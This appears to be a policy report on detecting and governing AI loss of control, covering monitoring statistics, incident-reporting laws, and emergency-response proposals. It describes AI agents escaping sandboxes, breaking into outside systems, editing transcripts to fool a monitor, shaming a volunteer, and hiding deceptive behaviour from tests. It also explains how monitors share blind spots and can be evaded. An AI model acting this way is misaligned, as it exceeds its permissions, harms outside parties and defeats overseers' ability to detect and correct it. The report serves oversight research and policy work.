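Governments and researchers outside the AI companies have less information to work with. They can use open-source intelligence, which means collecting and analysing publicly available information. *Signals in the Noise* examines how this could detect loss of control, drawing on 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigations and AI. It covers two scenarios. In one, an AI agent escapes and gathers resources. In the other, an organisation uses an agent legitimately, but the agent drifts beyond what its operators intended. Today's AI systems already have the abilities this second scenario would require.

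The study lists 12 kinds of trace and prioritises three ways of finding them. The most developed is to collect conversations that users post online. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded nearly 95 per cent of them, and a better one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Merging duplicates among the 895 posts that scored 5 or more left 698 incidents.

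Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. Changes in AI behaviour may explain part of the difference, but so may wider use of agents and better reporting by users. No incident scored 9, and one scored 8. In that one, a volunteer had rejected an agent's contribution to a widely used piece of software, and the agent published a blog post shaming him.

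Another approach is to monitor infrastructure. Frontier models run in the data centres of a few companies, so an escaped agent that relies on such a model has to keep contacting those data centres. One specialist called monitoring this traffic the most reliable strategy today. *Signals in the Noise* presents all three approaches as possible without help from AI companies, which seems too optimistic for this one. Network and cloud companies see most of the traffic, and outsiders would struggle to tell an escaped agent from the many programs that contact the same services legitimately. The study rates detecting unexpected connections or copying as hard without regulatory access.

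The remaining approach is to compare what a system tells its operators with what it does. The specialists thought the best signs were an agent doing far more than its task required, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Public records such as budgets and procurement contracts can also show that an institution is coming to depend on AI, which could help reveal a slow handover of decisions.

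Outsiders cannot see the most useful evidence, such as a company's internal logs. An agent inside a company's own cloud is almost impossible to observe unless somebody leaks data or makes a mistake, and an agent on a private computer leaves almost no public trace. An agent can also look like an ordinary user. A security engineer told the researchers that years of attempts to flag odd behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that descriptions of known threats written by people worked better. This is discouraging because loss of control may take a form nobody has seen before.

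In June, the researchers had no confirmed case on which to test their ideas. The summer's incidents now provide one, with mixed results. OpenAI's agents presumably ran on models inside the company's own systems, so outsiders watching traffic to AI providers would probably have seen nothing unusual. The wiki messages were public for months before researchers found them, so public data could have given a warning, but only if somebody had been looking.

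### Why the signs can mislead

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that UK government researchers helped to create, measures how well frontier models recognise tests. Recognising a test can distort the result, because a model may behave well if it expects testers to be watching, or badly if it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. One of Anthropic's incidents resembles the second case. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model noted in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, but it decided the environment was staged and continued. Its software then ran on 15 outside systems.

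Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested increased its covert behaviour. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same even when they mentioned being tested. Both findings can be true, because whether a model mentions a test does not reliably show whether the test affects its behaviour. Counting such remarks is therefore a poor way to correct a test result.

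*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models. More realistic tests would help, but the UK case study suggests that some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

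Companies also keep many warning signs private. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam says he believes the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but cannot be sure, because reporting is still voluntary. Some laws now require companies to report certain incidents, but staff must first recognise the warning signs.

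In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 calls for a council of AI companies and intelligence officials that would meet weekly and report to one person in the White House. The article compares the present with the ignored warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Challenger explosion. A council could connect cases that look minor separately, provided companies were frank with it. But the historical examples all come from disasters, and a council would also see the many similar warnings that come to nothing, which are mostly forgotten afterwards.

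Indicators can also stop working once AI systems learn to avoid triggering them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception* concludes that no detection method is sufficient alone and that systems may adapt to measures against deception. Training can accidentally cause such adaptation. In an experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, researchers planted deceptive behaviour in models and then gave them safety training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide the behaviour better.

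OpenAI's agents went further and tried to alter their transcripts to defeat a check they had inferred from a research paper. Publishing the exact details of an indicator can therefore weaken it. Governments could publish general categories of indicators but keep the precise tests private. They could also rely more on records of connections and computing use, which are harder to fake than an agent's written reasoning.

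### How many alarms are real?

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 100,000 agent tasks, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

The monitor raises 95 real alarms. It also raises 999 false ones, because 1 per cent of 99,900 harmless tasks is a large number. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. The general formula is:

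Share of alarms that are real = (r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the proportion of tasks that are dangerous, s is the proportion of dangerous tasks the monitor catches, and f is the proportion of harmless tasks it flags by mistake.

Now suppose the company acts only when two monitors agree. Each has the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

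| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 999 | About 9 per cent |
| Two independent monitors must agree | About 90 | About 10 | About 90 per cent |

The second monitor removes nearly all the false alarms, but the company now misses about 10 dangerous events instead of 5.

Real dangers can be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, it found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, only about 1 in 250 of the invented monitor's alarms would be real. In the study of posts on X, about 1 in 200 of those that passed the first filter were judged to be real cases, although the researchers had deliberately set that filter to let doubtful cases through.

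As misbehaviour spreads, a larger share of alarms are real. If 3 in 100 tasks were dangerous, about three in four of the same monitor's alarms would be real, and the total number of alarms would rise from about 1,100 to about 3,800. A sudden increase in alarms is therefore itself a warning, even if staff have learned that most individual alarms are false.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

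A 9 per cent chance of danger can be a good reason to act. The cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use to decide when a warning is worth heeding, compares the price of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

Act when p > C / L

If harm has probability p and acting would avoid a loss of L, doing nothing loses p × L on average. Acting is therefore better on average whenever its cost, C, is less than p × L.

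Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pausing a test costs $1 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million if the alarm is correct. An alarm is then worth pausing for if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being correct, so the company should pause when the chance is 9 per cent. Across the 100,000 tasks it would pause 1,094 times at a cost of about $1.1 billion and avoid losses of $9.5 billion, even though more than nine pauses in ten would be unnecessary.

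A more expensive response needs stronger evidence. If closing a data centre cost $20 million and avoided a $100 million loss, the chance of that loss would have to exceed 20 per cent to justify it. The company should then wait until the second monitor also raised an alarm. It could pause the test after the first alarm while it checked.

If the second monitor raises no alarm, the probability of danger falls to about 0.5 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent threshold, so the company can resume the test. But if the possible loss were $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent and the test should stay paused. Requiring two monitors to agree is therefore sensible when the possible loss is moderate but dangerous when it is very large.

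Under the same rule, a company may ignore an alarm that the public would want it to heed. Suppose the company would bear only $5 million of the $100 million loss and its victims the rest. A $1 million pause is then worthwhile for the company only if the chance of the loss is above 20 per cent, so it carries on after an alarm that implies a 9 per cent chance. Regulation or liability can correct this by making the company count the harm to others.

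The rule needs reliable numbers, and nobody has them for catastrophic AI accidents. If officials treat the possible loss as unlimited, any alarm justifies even the most extreme measure. Frequent false alarms are also a problem, since staff who have seen hundreds of them may stop checking. The rule is most useful for cheap, reversible steps. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff could have asked how much a few hours' pause would cost, without being sure that the agents were dangerous.

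### Monitors that fail together

The improvement from 9 to 90 per cent depends on the two monitors making independent mistakes. If the second were an exact copy of the first, 91 per cent of the alarms would still be false. If the second monitor repeated only 1 in 10 of the first one's false alarms, the share of alarms that are real would fall from about 90 to about 47 per cent. If it repeated half of them, the share would be about 15 per cent.

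Shared blind spots are even more dangerous. A cautious company that acts when either monitor raises an alarm would miss only about 1 dangerous event in 400 if the monitors were independent. If both monitors overlook the same events, for instance because both read the same written reasoning and the agent has learned to disguise it, the company still misses 5 in 100. It may also be more confident, because two monitors have found nothing.

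AI systems that monitor other AI systems are likely to share weaknesses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried averaging the scores of two AI models and found that no pair beat the best model alone. Similar mistakes by the models could explain this, but so could a weaker second model. METR's investigators found a related weakness when the AI they used to read the agents' records adopted those agents' point of view. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to think the AI would sabotage their work, but expects that to change with future models.

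Monitors are more independent when they use different evidence and answer to different organisations. One might read an agent's reasoning while another, which doesn't rely on the same model, watches its network connections. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion in its own systems while OpenAI was unaware of it. The agents tried to alter their transcripts at OpenAI, but that could not have hidden them from Hugging Face.

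## Who must report AI incidents, to whom and how fast?

In July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward. Legislators wrote reporting laws to speed up such disclosures by requiring companies to report incidents they know about to a public authority within a fixed time. The European Union and California already have such laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the reporting duty in Illinois starts a year later. The US federal government has only a voluntary scheme for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

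### Europe's deadlines

The European Union's *AI Act* requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

The Act doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

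A signatory's reporting deadline depends on the harm its model helped to cause. It must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and a breach of fundamental rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. A cybersecurity breach may need faster reporting than a death because it may still be spreading when the company finds it. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

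The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must record which of these details it does not yet know. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

This list of triggers does not include loss of control, although the Code treats it as a systemic risk. A company would not have to report an agent that ignored its operator's orders for a day and harmed nobody. The closest trigger is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. It is a trigger because the Code counts it as a serious cybersecurity breach.

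The Act also has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that filters job applications or helps to run critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes their purpose as an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The deadlines are similar, at two, ten or 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so this part of the warning system is not yet in place.

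### The American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
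- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

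California therefore lists loss of control as a reportable incident, but only when it hurts somebody or does damage on that scale. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

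The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. Large developers must also give the state three named contacts. The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

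Illinois followed in July. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that it is the first state to require yearly independent audits, which could catch a company that fails to report. Both the audits and the reporting duty begin in 2028.

| Law | Start of reporting duty | Is loss of control named? | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
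|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Not as a trigger | Serious harm to infrastructure, cybersecurity, people, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Already in force | Yes, if it causes death or injury | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
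| New York | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if it causes death or injury | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | Probably, since California's law was its model | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

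The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have triggered a report under California's law. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion and no model weights left OpenAI. Only the provision on deception might apply, because agents altered their transcripts during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that this did not make a catastrophe more likely.

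Under the European Code, developers must report a cyberattack by a model within five days. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day, well within the limit. But by then the attack had been over for a week, and nearly two months had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents going online without permission. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because the reporting period had not begun during the attack.

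### What the laws miss

Reporting rules are known to be weak for models that only a company's own staff use, and California has partly addressed this. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state has to agree to the change. California's incident rules also cover internal models, but the threshold for harm is high. Europe's threshold is lower, but its research exemption may exclude such models. An incident in which an unreleased model breaks into another company and hurts nobody can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model.

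In California and New York, the duty to report also falls on whoever trained the model. These laws don't require an outside evaluator to tell anyone when its test goes wrong. This matters because, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026), Anthropic's three incidents followed a configuration mistake at its testing partner, Irregular.

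These laws barely cover near misses. The European Code mentions them twice. A company must include data on near misses in its report on a serious incident if they seem connected to it. A near miss also requires a company to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office, but only if it seriously weakens the company's case that the risk is acceptable, which the company judges for itself.

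An agent's failed breakout on 8 May shows how slow this route is. OpenAI was not obliged to report it at the time. If the July incident had fallen under the Code and counted as resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the model, the root-cause analysis would have been due in late September. The failed breakout would naturally appear in that analysis, so OpenAI could have waited more than four months to report it.

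Victims are often the first to know of an incident, but the laws make little use of what they know. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could in principle have used this route on 16 July. But the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is hard for a victim to answer without knowing whose model attacked it. The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Neither the Code's reporting rules nor the California and New York laws require a developer to warn the victim.

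Incident reports also tend to stay in the country where they are filed. California's law lets state officials pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Neither law would have required anyone to tell the Australian government when an OpenAI agent got into one of its websites in June. Governments could fill this gap by agreeing to notify each other, but only for incidents that companies report domestically.

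### The European inquiries

The summer's incidents are the first big test of the European rules. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts, who include Yoshua Bengio. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. On the experts' advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor use of their models.

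KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how the two firms had changed their risk assessments since. An incident report should contain most of these facts, so a working reporting system would have given them to the Commission months earlier, in the summer.

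Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though the decision could slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. A formal case could lead to a fine and worsen relations with Washington, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

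The legal dispute is about when the AI Act begins to apply. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market and exempts everything before that as research and testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

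The Act's wording gives that second argument some support. Article 55 (European Union, 2024) requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. That phrase would have little effect if the law ignored everything before a sale. The companies can answer that Article 55 binds only providers of models that are on the market, and that the research model was never on the market. The Commission's case looks stronger for the minority of agents that ran on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

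The official's reading, that the law applies only once a model has escaped and done something in Europe, would be easier to defend in court but much less useful for early warning. Companies would have to report break-ins but not sandboxes that nearly failed. If the law covers risks during development, the Commission could ask about the test environment before anything escaped.

### Hiring people to watch

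The Commission does not want to rely only on company reports. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, it quietly signed contracts in late 2025 with METR, EquiStamp (an American firm that stress-tests AI) and Epoch AI (a non-profit that tracks AI progress). The three organisations are to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing and spot signs that a model is evading human oversight. According to the procurement records, loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats".

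The contracts predate the summer's incidents, so the Commission was already worried about this. Outside experts can tell officials what to ask a company for and whether its answers make sense. They cannot inspect a company that refuses them access, though the Commission has been able to demand access to models since August. METR also has working relationships with the companies it would help to supervise. Few organisations have its expertise without such ties, so the Commission would benefit from having more than one contractor check any finding about a particular company.

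### A proposal for warnings across the industry

Mehta (2026) proposes a more ambitious design in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July 2026. It draws on the reforms that followed the 2008 banking crisis. Before the crisis, regulators checked banks one at a time and missed risks that were building up across all of them. Macro-prudential rules address the whole system. Mehta wants the same approach for AI models that companies use internally, because those are often the most capable versions and the least regulated.

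The first layer is a route for reports. The people who may file one, whom Mehta calls finders, include a company's own evaluation teams, testers it has hired, independent researchers with a secure channel, and government evaluators. They sort what they find into four categories, and each report goes on to a group of specialists:

| Category of report | Examples | Likely working group |
|---|---|---|
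| Dual-use capabilities | Skill at hacking, biology, chemistry or persuasion | Cyber, or biology and chemistry |
| Signs of autonomy and loss of control | Copying itself out, acquiring resources, avoiding oversight | Autonomy and loss of control |
| Security compromises | Stolen models, attacks through suppliers, insiders | Model theft and sabotage |
| Failures of alignment | Hidden backdoors, wrongly learned goals | Autonomy and loss of control |

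Persuasion has no obvious group to receive it, a small gap that a pilot would expose quickly.

All reports first go to a government coordinator, who ranks them by how much damage the model could do, whether the compromise is confirmed or only possible, and whether other companies have sent similar reports. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports, and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, could assess them. Other countries would use their own institutions and a shared form.

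The working groups consist of government evaluators, academics, other outside experts and a rotating set of company engineers. The engineers must stand aside when a report concerns their own employer. Each group agrees in advance how to respond to a given case, for example by isolating a network or withdrawing a system's access. The most extreme cases go to the National Security Council in the White House.

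This route would have covered events that the current laws miss. The breakout attempt of 8 May would have qualified as a clear sign of autonomy, whether or not anyone was hurt. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff could have reported agents exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network. The coordinator could then have compared that with reports of escapes from other companies' tests, and a group outside OpenAI could have questioned the advice to keep the test running. All of this assumes that somebody at OpenAI would have sent the report, and in May and June its staff had no rules for escalating such behaviour even internally.

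### Safety buffers

Banks must hold more capital when they take more risk. The second layer applies the same idea to AI, so that a riskier model needs stronger safeguards, including stricter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. Three scores determine how much is enough. The first is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many other systems and users it could affect. Both A and R range from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, a model with C = 100 and A = 0.9 in a sealed test environment might have R = 0.01 and score 0.9. If the seal fails and the model's true reach is 0.5, the score should have been 45, which is 50 times as high.

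OpenAI's test environment had this problem. Anyone scoring the agents in June would have scored their reach as tiny, because they were supposed to have no internet access. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum value of R for highly capable models, but a small minimum would not make up for a factor of 50.

The second score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deeper access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 with full access to the model, but as only 20 through the ordinary public interface alone. Officials could use this weighting on its own to show how limited some "external testing" is.

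The third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. A model that recognises the tests could score highly without being consistently safe.

Mehta acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. Neither American agency has a mandate to require AI incident reports, so the scheme would have to start as a voluntary pilot. Companies could manipulate their scores, as banks did with their risk calculations. A government could also misuse the system to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, so Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials use the data and an expiry date unless legislators renew the scheme. The comparison with banking is imperfect because nobody can audit "AI capability" as they audit a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. No government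 has tried the proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. The reporting route is the stronger half of the proposal because it would be useful even without agreement on the scores.

### What aviation did

Civil aviation had the same problem of warnings staying within one company. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

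The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. Staff remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it and has no power to punish a pilot. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must notify accident investigators of a crash immediately.

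Aviation has a compulsory channel for reporting accidents and a protected one for reporting near misses. AI has only the beginnings of a compulsory channel. The protected channel would be hard to copy, mainly because there are so few AI companies.

AI incident reports are harder to anonymise than pilots' reports, because a pilot's report is one of roughly 100,000 a year, while the state laws cover only a handful of AI developers. Removing OpenAI's name from an account of hundreds of agents organising themselves through a package store would have hidden very little from its competitors. California is due to publish anonymised summaries of its incident reports from 2027, and it may be able to say almost nothing without identifying somebody. An AI reporting channel could publish only the technical lesson, such as "check whether your sandboxes share a service with an outside connection". That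 loses detail, but it would have been enough to help other companies in June.

Pilots report incidents partly to protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and may fear for their jobs if they report. California protects staff who deal with critical safety risks from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who has seen AI agents leaving each other notes would struggle to meet that standard. A protected channel for AI incidents would have to accept reports from people who are not sure that anything is wrong.

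Companies worry that reporting an incident will expose them to lawsuits. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will hold in practice. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but its law does not bar their use in court. The FAA's waiver does not stop a victim from suing either, but a near miss usually has no victim. Legislators could therefore give strong legal protection to reports of near misses and leave liability for real harm as it is. Hugging Face would then keep any claim against OpenAI, while a company that reported a failed breakout would risk little.

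Leaks are harder to deal with, because a good report may describe an unfixed flaw that attackers could use. Mehta would keep model weights, user data and commercial secrets out of the reports. Even so, companies may hesitate to report their weaknesses to an agency that also enforces export controls, or to a Commission that can fine them 3 per cent of turnover. Aviation avoided this conflict by having NASA collect the reports. An AI security institute that tests models but cannot punish anyone could collect AI incident reports, provided the law stopped it from passing them to the regulator.

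## What would governments and companies do in an emergency?

An incident report can take days to reach an official, and some emergencies would unfold faster than that. In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an unreleased model when a group of its agents escapes the test environment. Over a weekend, the agents use stolen logins to obtain computing power from cloud companies in three countries, and some of them begin to interfere with payments at several banks. Nobody instructed the agents to do this, and the source of the activity is unknown at first.

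No government has dealt with a loss-of-control emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US federal government could detect and prepare for three plausible AI emergencies, including loss of control. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan still left questions about implementation and legal authority unanswered.

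Companies are also planning for emergencies, though partly for the political consequences. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms preparing for a political revolt that might follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, which would not help contain an attack. OpenAI says its teams also discuss a range of emergency scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

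### Noticing that something is wrong

The company running the agents can act first, and it needs no special legal power because it owns the test. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant new regulation, only developers are likely to catch an AI system working against them while a response within a single data centre would still be enough.

That depends heavily on the companies' own monitoring. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little checking by independent evaluators. They recommend using standard benchmarks, sharing more information and tracking computing resources. Tracking would help in the invented case, because a sudden growth in rented servers might show up before any bank lost a payment.

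If the company misses the escape, the banks would notice failed payments and unfamiliar logins, which look like an ordinary cyberattack. They would probably tell their own supervisors, who have no particular reason to think of AI.

### Finding out who did it

Officials need to know what caused an emergency before they can choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes crisis exercises at RAND in which participants wanted incompatible responses to the same cyberattack, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to shut the AI down.

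The participants also recognised that the US government has limited means of observing an AI system's behaviour. Officials would depend on data from the owners and operators of the affected networks, and most people able to interpret that data work for AI companies. So the firm that knows most about the agents may also be liable for them. In July, officials would have had to wait for OpenAI to come forward.

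Governments could become somewhat less dependent on AI companies. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. A California state report of 16 November goes further, proposing that licensed outside organisations continuously assess frontier models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In an emergency, officials could then consult assessors who already knew the model and did not work for the company that made it.

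### Declaring an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating risks. The researchers want developers to write precise escalation rules and rehearse them regularly. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rules on 27 June, when they advised that the test could continue.

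The United States has no law written for this decision, but officials can use laws written for other purposes. In June the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). So Washington can restrict a model quickly, but export controls govern who may receive a product and would probably do little about agents that had already left their maker's network.

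The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The secretary of homeland security would decide whether to use the bill's powers after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including an AI system that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended, and unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

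A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The hypothetical emergency might still fall outside the bill. The bill's emergency provisions generally cover behaviour outside controlled testing, and Anadolu Agency doubts that the OpenAI incident would have triggered them. The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a model that only the company's own researchers use may not be covered. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the secretary is supposed to stop one in progress.

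California's proposal seems to fit the case better. State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and the order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it. But this is only a recommendation that the legislature would have to pass. Congress is no further along. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

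### Choosing how hard to hit

Somani and colleagues say relatively little about containment beyond asking developers for rapid and flexible measures. They warn that ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher continues from roughly this point with a framework for the response itself.

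He divides the cases people can still recover from into two types. In an accidental loss of control, agents go wrong because they interact too fast or people depend on them too much. For these cases he proposes circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. In an adversarial loss of control, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Governments would then escalate in deliberate steps, each of which needs approval at a higher level and stays in place until somebody has verified the threat is over.

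His measures fall into three classes by severity:

| Class | If the system resists control | If agents fail by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
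| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting cross-border links |

A circuit-breaker should also fail safe. If somebody compromises the mechanism, the system should disconnect instead of carrying on.

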